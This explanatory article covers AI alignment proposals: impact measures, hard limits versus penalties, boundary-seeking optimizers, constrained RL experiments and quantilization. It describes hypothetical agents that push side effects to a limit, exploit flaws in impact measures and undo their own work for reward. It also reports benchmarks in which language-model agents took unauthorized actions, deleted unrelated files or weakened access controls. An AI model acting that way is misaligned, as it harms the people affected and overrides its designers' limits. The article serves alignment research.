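# Can mild optimization and quantilization stop an AI from pushing side effects up to an impact limit?

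## What are impact limits and mild optimization?

An impact limit is a ceiling on how much an AI agent may change the world while carrying out a task. Mild optimization, also called soft optimization, covers any design in which an agent pursues its goal without searching for the most extreme solution. Both ideas come from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Both respond to the concern that designers can rarely write down everything they care about, and that a capable agent optimizing hard for an incomplete goal may do a lot of damage.

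In the usual toy example, a user asks an AI to paint one car pink. The example appears in *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on alignment. Suppose the designers built the AI to raise a score, U, which equals 1 when at least one car has a coat of pink paint and 0 otherwise. U is a proxy utility, which means it stands in for what the designers want but captures only part of it. The car's owner also wants the windows clean, the fence next door undamaged and the neighbours unharmed, but U measures none of these. An action's hidden cost is the harm it causes that U leaves out.

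A maximizer is an agent that always takes the available action with the highest expected U. Although U can't exceed 1, such an agent has reason to keep going after it finishes the car, because no plan makes a pink car completely certain. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success ranks above a plan with a 0.999 chance, so the agent can raise expected U by keeping spare paint, then by building a second car in case the first attempt fails, then by posting guards at the garage. According to Arbital, if converting all reachable matter into pink cars makes success very slightly more probable, then that plan maximizes expected utility.

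Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, observed that when an objective depends on only k of the n variables that describe the world, an optimizer will often push the other variables to extreme values. Taylor et al. (2016) quote him in their survey of open problems in alignment. The objective gives those other variables no weight, so a maximizer will accept any damage to them in exchange for even a slight gain on the objective.

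*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer whose preferences are too complex to codify and an agent that knows its environment and picks whichever policy scores best on a proxy. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective that rewards outcomes leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about those preferences. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network just falls over, and it would need competence to do anything worse. Mild optimization is an attempt to drop the model's assumption that the agent finds the exact optimum of its proxy.

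### Impact measures and baselines

Another response leaves U incomplete and limits how much the agent may disturb its environment. The aim is to prevent side effects, which Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described on the podcast AXRP as impacts on the environment that the agent doesn't need in order to achieve its objective. Her example is an agent that takes the direct path across a room and breaks a vase it could have gone around. For the car painter, side effects range from drips on the driveway to a town with no paint left in its shops. An impact measure is a rule that scores how much a plan changes the world, regardless of whether the change is good.

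Impact is measured as change from a baseline. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) use the world in which the AI is never turned on as the baseline. In their setup, the start signal travels down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. "On" and "off" then both have some probability, so the agent can estimate how different the future looks given each. To make the comparison workable, one of their proposals describes the world by millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. These variables don't have to matter in themselves, because the idea is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

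Later measures are based on what remains possible after the agent has acted. *Impact Regularization*, by Turner, Multicore and colleagues, describes the two main ones. Relative reachability measures how many states of the world the agent can still reach. Once the vase is broken, for example, the agent can't reach any state in which it is intact. Attainable utility preservation measures how well the agent could still achieve a set of auxiliary goals. It penalizes gains in this ability as well as losses, in the hope of keeping the agent from taking control of the future away from people.

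The choice of baseline in these measures affects how the agent behaves. Krakovna's experiments in small simulated worlds include a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a person. If the designers reward an agent for keeping many states reachable, it has an incentive to push the sushi off the belt, because eating the sushi makes some states unreachable. Comparing the outcome with what would happen if the agent did nothing removes this incentive, since the person eats the sushi in that baseline as well.

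Inaction can be a harmful baseline, though. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. They also discuss offsetting, in which the agent undoes what its task achieved to bring the world back to the baseline. In their example, the agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. The car painter could likewise strip off the pink paint once it has its score.

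A good impact measure might prevent disasters without requiring a full account of human values. Armstrong and Levinstein contrast this approach with the standard method of adding safety conditions to the goal. The designer starts with "don't kill anyone", soon needs a clause about imprisoning people, and has to keep extending the list as the AI becomes more powerful. Arbital's *Low impact* argues that an AI might learn "have fewer side effects" from a manageable amount of training because the idea may have a simple core, whereas "have no bad effects" depends on everything people value. A list of forbidden effects also fails when the agent gains an ability that the list's writers didn't anticipate.

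Krakovna calls the aim "minimalistic value alignment", but she doubts that a useful measure can ignore values entirely. She cites Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether that matters depends on whether it was ordinary water, and counting displaced molecules can't settle the question. Chaotic systems raise a similar problem. Every action eventually alters the weather, so a crude measure may give all plans the same maximum score and no longer affect which one the agent picks. The realistic hope is a measure that needs much less information about human values than a complete utility function would. According to Arbital, even the simple core, if there is one, has not yet been stated compactly.

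### Penalties and limits

Most proposals subtract the impact score from the goal. The agent maximizes

U(plan) − λ × impact(plan),

where the weight λ sets the cost of each unit of impact. Every side effect then has a price, down to the vase and the drip on the driveway. Under an impact limit the agent instead maximizes U(plan) over all plans for which

impact(plan) ≤ R,

where R is the highest impact score that the designers will allow.

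Some invented numbers show the difference between a penalty and a limit. The car-painting agent can brush the car in the garage, with impact 4 and a 0.99 chance of success. It can spray the car in the street, with impact 30 and a 0.995 chance. Or it can buy up the town's paint, close the road and post guards, with impact 98 and a 0.9999 chance. With a penalty of λ = 0.001 per unit of impact, the plans are worth about 0.986, 0.965 and 0.902, so the agent chooses the first. With a limit of R = 100 and no penalty, all three plans are allowed, and the agent chooses the third because it is the most likely to succeed.

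A penalty is not safe by default either. When its weight λ is 0.00005, the road closure again scores highest, at 0.995, compared with 0.9935 for the spray and 0.9898 for the brush. Lindner and colleagues stress the importance of this weight, since too low a value lets harmful plans through and too high a value stops the agent from working at all. A designer who lowers λ step by step may find that the agent goes directly from doing nothing to being dangerous.

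The case for an impact limit is that it allows ordinary work and rules out only disasters, which requires some idea of what a disaster is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which leaves people worse off than if nobody had deployed it but is hardly a catastrophe. The paper therefore uses a scale. The upper end is the value people would get with no agent deployed. The lower end is "orthogonal value", the value of a course of events unconnected with human preferences, roughly as if earlier generations had never improved anything. An agent's performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the upper end towards the lower.

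Their scale measures loss of value, while an impact measure counts change of any kind, so a designer who sets a limit has to convert between the two. Disaster begins at some true level of side effects, the catastrophe threshold T. The designer chooses the limit R without knowing T and hopes that R is below it.

The agent under R = 100 is not penalized for side effects below the limit, so it has no reason to spare the vase for the vase's sake. At most, it will go around the vase to save its allowance for something that raises U. A designer who wanted only to block catastrophes may accept some broken vases in return for a useful machine. But a maximizer's total side effects tend to rise towards the limit, because plans with larger side effects often score a little higher on U, as the road closure did. Boundary-seeking is this tendency of an optimizer to choose plans whose side effects lie at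 or just below the impact limit. It leaves almost no margin for error. If the designers set R slightly too high, or the measure underrates one kind of damage, the agent is likely to cause more harm than they meant to allow.

### Mild optimization

An impact limit or penalty changes what the agent searches for, but the agent still searches as hard as it can. Mild optimization is about limiting that effort. The mild car painter finds a plan that is good enough and likely enough to succeed, then carries it out without searching for a slightly higher chance of success. Taylor et al. describe wanting an AI that would "not try so hard", with plans that are clever enough but not maximally clever.

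Mild optimization has everyday precedents. Engineers stop training a model early so that it won't overfit its data, and game programmers limit a chess opponent's search depth so that it is fun to play. Taylor et al. also remarked, in 2016, that many AI systems were mild optimizers only because they lacked the resources to optimize harder, and that designers could rely on this less and less as systems improved. Making a system mild on purpose was harder, partly because it was unclear how to measure how much an agent optimizes.

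In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove that, under the conditions they assume, constraining an agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. This gives mild optimization some theoretical support, but only indirectly, because the result is about limiting what an agent can do, while a mild optimizer is supposed to hold back even when it could do more.

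An agent can be designed for low impact without being mild, or be mild without limiting its impact. An agent that minimizes its impact as hard as it can is still a maximizer. If it is asked to paint the car with the smallest possible footprint, it will work on the twentieth decimal place of that footprint. The *Low impact* entry gives the hypothetical example of such an agent spreading across galaxies to keep everything else in the state it would have been in if the agent had done nothing. A mild agent with no impact measure might find an easy plan, such as building a self-copying painting machine, that happens to cover the galaxies in pink cars without much effort on the agent's part.

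Arbital therefore treats impact limits and mild optimization as complementary. Any impact measure may contain a subtle flaw that gives a low score to some very harmful plan. If that plan offers a little more U than the plans whose impact really is low, a maximizer that can find it will choose it. A mild optimizer doesn't push as hard for the highest U, so it is less likely to exploit the flaw. The reasoning comes from computer security, where engineers try to make each part safe on its own, then assume it has a hole anyway and design the rest of the system to cope.

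This argument rests on plausibility, and its strength depends on where the impact measure's flaws are. If harmful plans that score low on the measure are rare and strange, an agent that settles for an ordinary good plan will seldom choose one. If the measure misses something common, such as paint fumes, ordinary plans will produce the fumes too, and mild optimization will hardly help. Similarly, if the designers set the impact limit too high, mild optimization protects people to the extent that ordinary plans stay well below it.

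Testing any of this requires a precise rule for searching less hard. The older idea of satisficing accepts any plan above a set standard, so it doesn't exclude the most extreme plan, which also meets the standard. The best-defined candidate is quantilization, proposed by Jessica Taylor. The agent starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the ways a person might paint a car, ranks them by expected U and picks at random from the top fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the agent's expected harm can then exceed that of the trusted distribution only by a fixed factor, which depends on how small the fraction is.

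Does choosing at random among good plans keep the agent away from the impact limit, when the best tenth of them may already have side effects close to it? How much useful work does the agent give up by choosing this way? Does the optimization stay mild when the agent makes thousands of choices in a row, or when it can build a stronger agent to do the job for it?

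## Why does a maximizer push its side effects up to the limit?

The car painter closed the road because that plan scored slightly higher than any other plan within the limit. The same thing happens with an agent that can choose any level of side effects, s, and can always reach a higher utility, U, by raising s. For any plan with s below the limit R, there is another with slightly larger side effects, still no greater than R, and a higher U. So only a plan with s equal to R can be the best.

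For example, suppose an agent's utility is U = √s, where s is the amount of side effects, and the limit on s is R = 10. The first unit of side effects raises U from 0 to 1, while the tenth raises it only from 3 to about 3.16. Each further unit adds less utility but always adds some, so a maximizer chooses s = 10. The slope of √s there is 1/(2√10), or about 0.158. This is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, the rate at which the agent's utility would rise as the limit increased. Raising R to 11 would increase U by about 0.154, slightly less than 0.158 because the slope falls as s grows.

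The limit doesn't always bind. Suppose U stops rising at 2 because the task is then complete. The agent reaches that point at s = 4 and has nothing to gain from the other six units, so the multiplier is zero. But a definite end may not guarantee this. Painting one car has a definite end, and the agent still found ways to make success more certain. The limit also has no effect when side effects don't help. Dripping paint on the driveway doesn't help paint the car, so the agent has no reason to drip up to its allowance. It pushes up the side effects that come with useful things, such as extra materials or control over who can interfere.

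Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result for constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. If every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest possible reward would exceed the budget, then every policy that earns the most reward within the budget uses all of it. This holds even if extra cost doesn't help at every step.

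The proof mixes two policies. Say the limit on expected impact is 10, and a cautious policy has an expected impact of 6 and earns a reward of 10. The best policy without a limit has an expected impact of 30 and earns 20. An agent that follows the high-impact policy in one run out of six, and the cautious one otherwise, has an expected impact of 10 and an expected reward of about 11.7. The cautious policy therefore wasn't the best one within the limit, and the same argument rules out any other policy whose expected impact is below the limit.

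In this example the average cost meets the budget, but one run in six has a cost of 30, which is a catastrophe if catastrophe begins at 25. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) proves that a policy that is optimal under a limit on expected cost can exceed a limit that has to hold at every moment of every run, and can exceed it by any amount. A limit on average side effects is therefore much weaker than a limit on each plan.

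### Hard limits and scaled penalties

Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind attainable utility preservation, compares a hard limit, under which the agent breaks ties in favour of lower impact, with a scaled penalty. Under the scaled penalty, the agent picks the plan with the highest value of

U(plan) − impact(plan)/R.

This is the penalty from the previous section with λ = 1/R, where R is an exchange rate between impact and utility. The rule doesn't forbid any plan outright.

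With U = √s and a penalty of 0.25 per unit, the agent adds side effects until the slope of U falls to 0.25, which happens at s = 4, where U = 2. If there were also a hard limit of 10, the agent would stop six units below it. A penalty of 0.158 per unit, the value of the multiplier, would bring the agent to exactly 10. The hard limit and the penalty can therefore produce the same choice, but the designer would have to know the utility curve to find the matching penalty. Using the same R for both rules doesn't produce the same choice. With R = 10, the scaled rule's penalty is only 0.1 per unit, so the agent continues to s = 25.

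The agent stops at a moderate level because its returns diminish. Suppose instead that U = 0.2s, so each unit of side effects adds the same utility. With a penalty of 0.25 per unit, the agent loses 0.05 on every unit and does nothing. With a penalty of 0.15, it gains 0.05 on every unit and continues until something else stops it. No per-unit penalty makes it prefer a moderate amount, but a hard limit of 10 still stops it at 10.

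Engineers who train robots also have to choose the weight of a penalty. *SafeDojo* (2026), which presents a training method for models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, notes that with a fixed weight, training can still favour high-reward behaviour that exceeds the cost budget. Its method raises the weight whenever the average cost exceeds the budget, which makes the penalty act more like a limit.

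### Turner's buffer theorem

Turner suggests starting with a very small R and raising it slowly until the agent does something useful. Under both rules, the agent chooses a plan with minimal impact, such as doing nothing, when R is small enough, and becomes an ordinary maximizer when R is large enough. The designer wants to stop between these extremes, before R is large enough for the agent to choose a catastrophic plan.

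Under the scaled rule, a plan with higher impact and higher U overtakes another plan once R exceeds the difference in impact divided by the difference in U. In the car-painting example, brushing the car beats doing nothing once R passes about 4. Spraying it in the street overtakes brushing at 5,200, and closing the road overtakes spraying at about 13,900. Under the hard limit, the agent switches to these three plans when the limit reaches 4, 30 and 98. The scaled rule leaves much more room before the agent closes the road because closing it adds very little U for its impact. Turner also proves that if no catastrophe comes before a particular reasonable plan as the hard limit rises, none comes before it as R rises under the scaled rule. This is part of why he prefers the scaled rule.

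He calls the range of R values α-buffered if no catastrophe can become the agent's choice until R is at least 1 + α times the value by which a reasonable plan has. For the scaled rule, with U between 0 and 1, he proves that an α-buffer exists if

(impact of the smallest catastrophe) / (impact of the largest reasonable plan) ≥ (1 + α) / (spread in U),

where the spread is the difference in U between the best and worst reasonable plans. The largest reasonable plan here means the one with the most impact, leaving out plans that another plan beats on U without having more impact.

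In Turner's example, the spread is 0.3 and catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans, so we can choose units in which reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1 and catastrophes at least 10. Once R reaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3, the best reasonable plan loses at most 0.3 to the penalty. It then does at least as well as any plan whose U is below that of the worst reasonable plan, so the agent has no reason to settle for something useless. A catastrophe loses at least 10/R and can't have a U above 1, so it can't beat doing nothing until R reaches 10. Since 10 is three times 3.3, this is a 2-buffer. If the worst reasonable plan has a U of 0.4, a catastrophe has to beat that plan too. It gains at most 0.6 in U over that plan for at least 9 more units of impact, so it can't beat it until R reaches 15.

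The bound on U matters because without it, an agent could find a plan valuable enough to outweigh any fixed penalty. The bound also lets the designer apply the theorem without knowing how badly U overrates a particular catastrophe or listing the available plans.

Most of the difficulty then lies in designing the impact measure. The theorem assumes that every catastrophe scores at least 10 times as high as a reasonable plan, including catastrophes that nobody has thought of. If the measure gave even one of them a score of 2, the ratio would fall from 10 to 2, and the theorem would no longer guarantee any buffer. Turner acknowledges that designers will have to estimate the ratio informally.

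The buffer is also relative, so it can't show whether R = 1 is a safe starting point. Turner suggests starting at the impact of making a single paperclip and using that as the step size. The theorem covers only one choice of plan, and side effects can add up over many choices.

### Why the edge is dangerous

If designers set the limit R at 10 and catastrophe begins at 9, a maximizer with U = √s pushes its side effects to 10 every time, so a small mistake in placing the limit causes a catastrophe on the first run. An agent whose side effects varied widely below the limit would cross 9 only some of the time, which is one reason to consider a quantilizer.

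Errors in the impact measure have a similar effect, even when the limit is in the right place. Suppose the measure is correct on average but can be wrong by up to 20 percent in either direction, and the agent has many plans at every level of side effects. A plan with true side effects of 12.5 scores 10 if the measure underrates it by 20 percent, so it is within the limit. If U depends on the true side effects, this plan gives the agent about 3.54, compared with 3.16 for a correctly measured plan at the limit. An agent searching for high U therefore chooses the plan with the largest underestimate, even if it doesn't know that the measure is wrong. A penalty has the same weakness, because the penalty on an underrated plan is too small.

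Arbital calls one form of this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor". When an impact measure blocks the agent's favourite plan, the next best plan may be a close variant that happens not to count as impact. The more a perfect measure would have held the agent back, the more the agent gains from finding such a variant. In the example, the multiplier gives this gain for each unit of side effects that escapes the measure: about 0.158 at a limit of 10 and about 0.224 at a limit of 5. A more capable agent also considers more plans, so it is more likely to find one whose impact the measure gets badly wrong.

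Some learning algorithms are designed to underestimate how much their actions consume. In *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, Brantley, Dudík and colleagues designed a planner that subtracts a bonus from its estimate of what each action consumes. The bonus is larger for actions the agent has rarely tried, to encourage exploration. Early in training, the planner therefore underestimates how close it is to its limit. This is reasonable when exceeding the limit means an advertiser runs out of money for the month, but much less reasonable when it could injure someone.

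### Would a lower limit be enough?

One could set R well below the level at which disaster seems likely. This works if the errors have a known maximum size. When the measure can be wrong by up to 20 percent, a limit of 8 keeps the true side effects at or below 10. U falls from 3.16 to 2.83, a loss of about 11 percent, which seems small for the protection it gives.

Brantley and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for an agent that must stay within a total budget B while it learns. The agent plans with a budget of (1 − ε)B instead, where ε is a bound on the accumulated learning error divided by B. With high probability, it then never exceeds B. It gives up at most 2Hε reward per episode on average, where H is the number of steps in an episode. A larger possible error requires a larger margin, so the agent may lose more reward.

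A margin can reduce reward far more when the work can't be scaled down smoothly. The car painter's gentlest plan has an impact of 4, so lowering the limit from 5 to 3.9 prevents any car painting. McMahan and Zhu prove that, when a limit has to hold at every moment, a tiny change in the budget can cause a sudden drop in the best achievable reward. They also show that planning under a smaller budget with a weaker kind of limit, such as a limit on expected cost, can produce a policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best one that respects the strict limit.

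In experiments with trained agents, stronger constraints kept the worst episodes within budget in some tasks but not in others. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested four kinds of stronger constraint in a navigation task with many hazards and a cost budget of 25. Reward fell towards zero, but the costliest tenth of episodes still averaged more than about 130. In two locomotion tasks, where simulated robots run under a speed limit, training with a lower internal budget brought the worst tenth within the real budget and kept the reward high. They argue that a margin works when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In the navigation task, the hazards may lie where the agent needs to go.

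*OmniPiano* (2026) reports a similar test with simulated robot hands that play the piano under a limit on motor power, which ranged from 4.32 to 144. One algorithm, CPO, earned less reward and played less accurately under the two strictest limits than under the two loosest. Another, CUP, showed no consistent benefit from a looser limit. Under the strictest limit, both were still over it at the end of training.

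If the limit is tightened to leave a safety margin, a maximizer that respects it will still push its measured impact up to the new limit. Lowering the limit from 10 to 8 or 5 also doesn't block a plan whose measured impact is 3 but whose true side effects are 1,000. It makes such a plan more attractive, because a tighter limit raises the multiplier on measured impact, which counts more heavily against plans whose side effects are measured accurately. A safety margin is still worth having, especially when returns diminish quickly, because it protects against moderate errors of a known size. Catastrophic side effects that the measure misses require another defence.

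### Do trained agents spend their budgets?

The theorem by Fan and colleagues describes the best possible policy, which training rarely finds. They tested their own algorithm, which steers cost towards the limit from above or below, in a task where a simulated robot drives to goals among hazards. It earned the most reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the two algorithms they compared it with settled well below the limit and earned less. The comparison covers only this one task. Fan and colleagues treat the unused allowance as a shortcoming and measure progress partly by how close the cost is to the limit, so they are aiming for the behaviour that alignment researchers worry about.

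Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained an agent that takes its cost budget as an input, so they could change the budget without retraining the agent. In a driving task, the agent's reward rose as they raised the budget. When they limited only the average cost, the mean was slightly below the budget, but many episodes went over it, and some cost more than twice the budget. This result matches the theory more closely than those of the other experiments. A version that penalized only the cost above the budget almost eliminated the average amount by which episodes exceeded it, with a fairly small loss of reward.

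Standard algorithms often exceed the limit. Tetteh and Fleming ran five of them on the same navigation task with a budget of 25 and measured the results over 100 episodes per training run.

| Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
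| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO stayed within the budget on average, but it earned little reward and still had episodes with very high costs. On two other tasks, mean costs ranged from 51 to 87. The way many of these algorithms enforce a limit may be partly responsible. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the standard Lagrangian penalty is zero until the mean cost exceeds the limit. Below the limit, nothing discourages further cost, and when cost estimates arrive late, the correction is late too.

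An agent's cost can exceed the limit because training failed to enforce the limit, rather than because of boundary-seeking. In a simulated racing task in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), one agent's cost near the end of training was 42.5 under a limit of 15 and 43.8 under a limit of 25. Training seems to have failed in this way here, since the limit hardly affected what the agent did. The comparison is only suggestive, because the first figure comes from a single run and the training settings differed slightly.

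Other agents stay well below their cost limit. On a simulated walking task with a limit of 15, *SGPC* (2026) reports an average cost of 1.8 and a reward of about 2,790 for its method, compared with a cost of 17.6 and a reward of about 1,871 for an older method, TD3-Lagrangian. A safer agent can therefore also get more reward if it is more skilled. But the cost in such tasks typically counts only the steps on which the robot exceeds a speed threshold. A robot could always run just below the threshold at zero cost, and the cost figures wouldn't show how close it was.

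The experiments suggest that agents approach the limit when the algorithm optimizes well and the behaviour that causes side effects earns reward. Weaker training can leave an agent above or below the limit. The most direct test would be to vary the limit and report how the side effects change, but few of the experiments do this.

Nobody seems to have run that test on language-model agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of runs, the agent took an unauthorized action with side effects, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8 percent when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4 percent for the other kinds of trap, which suggests that many of these agents misunderstood what they had permission to do. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) covers cases where coding agents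 finish a harmless task but also delete unrelated files or weaken access controls. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent with an allowance of side effects uses it up.

The closest tests for language models involve resource budgets. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to predict at each step how much more budget they would need and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many agents ran out of a budget of 5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), while one handed in a partial answer with nearly 4.95 million left. Agents that track a budget this poorly could exceed a side-effect limit or stop well short of it, even if they had an incentive to stop exactly at the limit.

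## How does a quantilizer choose, and what does it guarantee?

While a maximizer always takes the plan at the top of its ranking, a quantilizer draws one at random from the top part. To build one, a designer needs a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer then chooses in four steps:

1. It considers every action that has some probability under γ.
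2. It ranks these actions by expected proxy utility, U.
3. It goes down the ranking from the top until the actions' probabilities under γ add up to q.
4. It picks one of the actions it has passed, at random and in proportion to γ.

An agent that follows this rule is a q-quantilizer. The fraction q is a share of the total probability, not of the number of actions, so a single common action can fill the top tenth even when a thousand rare ones together would not.

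The table lists ten plans for the car painter, with invented numbers. The base probabilities are how often people would choose each plan, and the last column shows how often a 0.2-quantilizer chooses it.

| Plan | Base probability (γ) | Expected U | Hidden cost | Probability with q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy up the paint, close the road, post guards | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Take the car to a body shop | 0.09 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.45 |
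| Rent a spray booth | 0.06 | 0.997 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Spray the car in the street | 0.10 | 0.995 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Brush the car in the garage | 0.20 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Use a roller on the driveway | 0.15 | 0.98 | 2 | 0 |
| Use spray cans on the driveway | 0.14 | 0.95 | 3 | 0 |
| Use leftover house paint | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2 | 0 |
| Ask a friend to do it | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| Put it off | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

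The first three plans have a total base probability of 0.16. To reach 0.2, the quantilizer takes 0.04 of the street spray's 0.1. It then divides each share by 0.2 so that the probabilities add up to 1. Its expected U is about 0.997, compared with 0.897 for a painter who follows γ.

With q = 1, the top fraction is the whole distribution, so the quantilizer imitates γ. With q = 0.01, the top 1% contains only the road closure, so the quantilizer always chooses it, as a maximizer would. *How Useful Is Quantilization For Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes imitation and optimization as the two extremes of quantilization. Even with a tiny q, a quantilizer can only take actions that have some probability under γ. If no person would ever turn all reachable matter into pink cars, and γ reflects this, the quantilizer won't do it either.

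### The 1/q bound

The 0.2-quantilizer makes each of the first three plans five times as likely as it is under γ. It makes the street spray twice as likely and drops the rest. No plan becomes more than 1/0.2 = 5 times as likely. In general, if Q(a) is the probability that a q-quantilizer chooses action a, then

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

The quantilizer chooses each action entirely above the cut with probability γ(a)/q and never chooses an action below it. The action at the cut gets the remaining probability, which is at most γ(a)/q.

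Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of following γ. In the table, following γ has an expected hidden cost of 2.97, so the bound for the 0.2-quantilizer is 14.85. The quantilizer's actual expected hidden cost is 6.95, while a maximizer's is 100.

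In MIRI's two standard cases, a 0.1-quantilizer, which draws from the top 10 percent, has an expected cost of at most 10 times the base distribution's, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful, or how U came to overrate them.

The same inequality limits the probability of a disaster. If c(a) is 1 for disastrous actions and 0 for all others, the expected cost is the probability of a disaster. Suppose one in a million of the actions people would choose is disastrous. A 0.01-quantilizer then has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing a disastrous action, even if all the disastrous actions score extremely well on U.

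*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe even though nobody has inspected each apple. If the heap has 10,000 apples and the rotten one looks the best, an agent that maximizes looks will take it every time. A 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the 100 best-looking apples, so it takes the rotten one 1 percent of the time.

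The protection depends on how rarely people would choose the harmful plan. In MIRI's example, an AI with the goal of curing cancer could lower cancer rates by causing more deaths from some other terminal illness. This plan may score well if the designers specified the goal badly, but a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it if it is very improbable under γ.

The guarantee is relative to γ, so it depends on how safe γ is. If following γ leads to disaster in one case out of 100, the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is 1, which is no protection. Designers may also be tempted to lower q too far. *Embedded Agency* describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. In the car-painting example, lowering q from 0.2 to 0.05 to 0.01 raises expected U from 0.997 to 0.998 to 0.9999. A designer who looks only at U will see steady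 improvement while the probability of the road closure rises from 5 percent to 20 percent to 100 percent.

### Why no other policy does better

Other policies, such as imitating γ, also satisfy the 1/q bound. Suppose the designer knows only that the hidden costs aren't negative, and therefore requires the bound to hold for every possible cost function. Jessica Taylor proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected U of all the policies that meet this requirement.

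The proof has two steps. The first shows that any such policy, P, must satisfy P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a. If some action a* had a probability greater than γ(a*)/q, we could choose a cost function that is 1/γ(a*) for a* and zero for every other action. The base distribution's expected cost would be γ(a*) × 1/γ(a*) = 1. The policy's expected cost would be P(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q. This would break the bound, so no such action exists.

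If a* has zero probability under the base distribution γ, then γ's expected harm is zero however harmful a* is. Any policy that sometimes takes a* can then do unlimited harm compared with γ, so an acceptable policy must never take it.

The second step is to find the highest expected U that these caps allow, where each action's probability can be at most γ(a)/q. The quantilizer's policy achieves this. It gives the action with the highest U as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the second-highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. If a policy gave some probability to a lower action while a higher one was still below its cap, moving probability to the higher one would increase expected U. In the table, the caps for the first three plans are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.30, which leaves 0.20 for the street spray.

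The proof also shows why the choice has to be random. An agent that always takes one action a makes it 1/γ(a) times as likely as it is under γ, which is a factor of a million if there are a million equally likely actions. Carey points out that the same problem affects agents that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of U and similarity to human demonstrations. They usually choose a fairly ordinary action, but if that action has a hidden flaw, they run into it every time.

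The quantilizer is the best policy when the designer can't rule out any particular pattern of hidden harm. A designer who knows that closing the road is harmful can just remove that plan.

### Choosing against an adversary

The same result can be stated as a game between the designer and an adversary. The designer picks a policy. The adversary sees the policy, but not which action the random draw will produce, and then assigns each action a hidden cost representing its harm. The expected hidden cost under γ can be at most k. Without this limit, the adversary could make every action terrible, and no policy would be any good.

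The adversary should spend the whole budget on the action whose probability the policy has raised the most relative to γ. Suppose the budget is 1 and the designer has built a maximizer. The road closure has a base probability of 0.01, so the adversary can give it a hidden loss of 100, and the maximizer incurs all of it. Against the 0.2-quantilizer, the same move causes an expected loss of only 5. Assigning a loss of about 11.1 to the body shop also uses up the budget and causes the same expected loss. No other attack does better, because the quantilizer doesn't raise any plan's probability by more than a factor of 5.

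The quantilizer's true expected value, after subtracting hidden costs, is therefore at least

expected U − k/q.

A smaller q raises the first term but also raises the possible loss. Suppose U is spread evenly from 0 to 10 under γ, and k is 0.05 in the same units. The guaranteed value is then 10 − 5q − 0.05/q. It is 4.95 at q = 1, rises to 9 at q = 0.1, and falls back to 4.95 at q = 0.01. At q = 0.005 it is slightly below zero, so an agent that did nothing would give the designer a better guarantee.

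*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests setting q in a similar way, using a bound on how wrong the proxy might be. The agent then optimizes less in unfamiliar situations, where it knows less about the true utility. But someone has to estimate k, and if the estimate is too low, q will be too low as well.

Assuming an adversary is a way of being cautious and doesn't require believing that the world is hostile. This worst-case assumption is more reasonable for an optimizer than for a person who chooses casually, because an agent that searches for high U will tend to find the actions that U overrates, just as the maximizer found errors in the impact measure.

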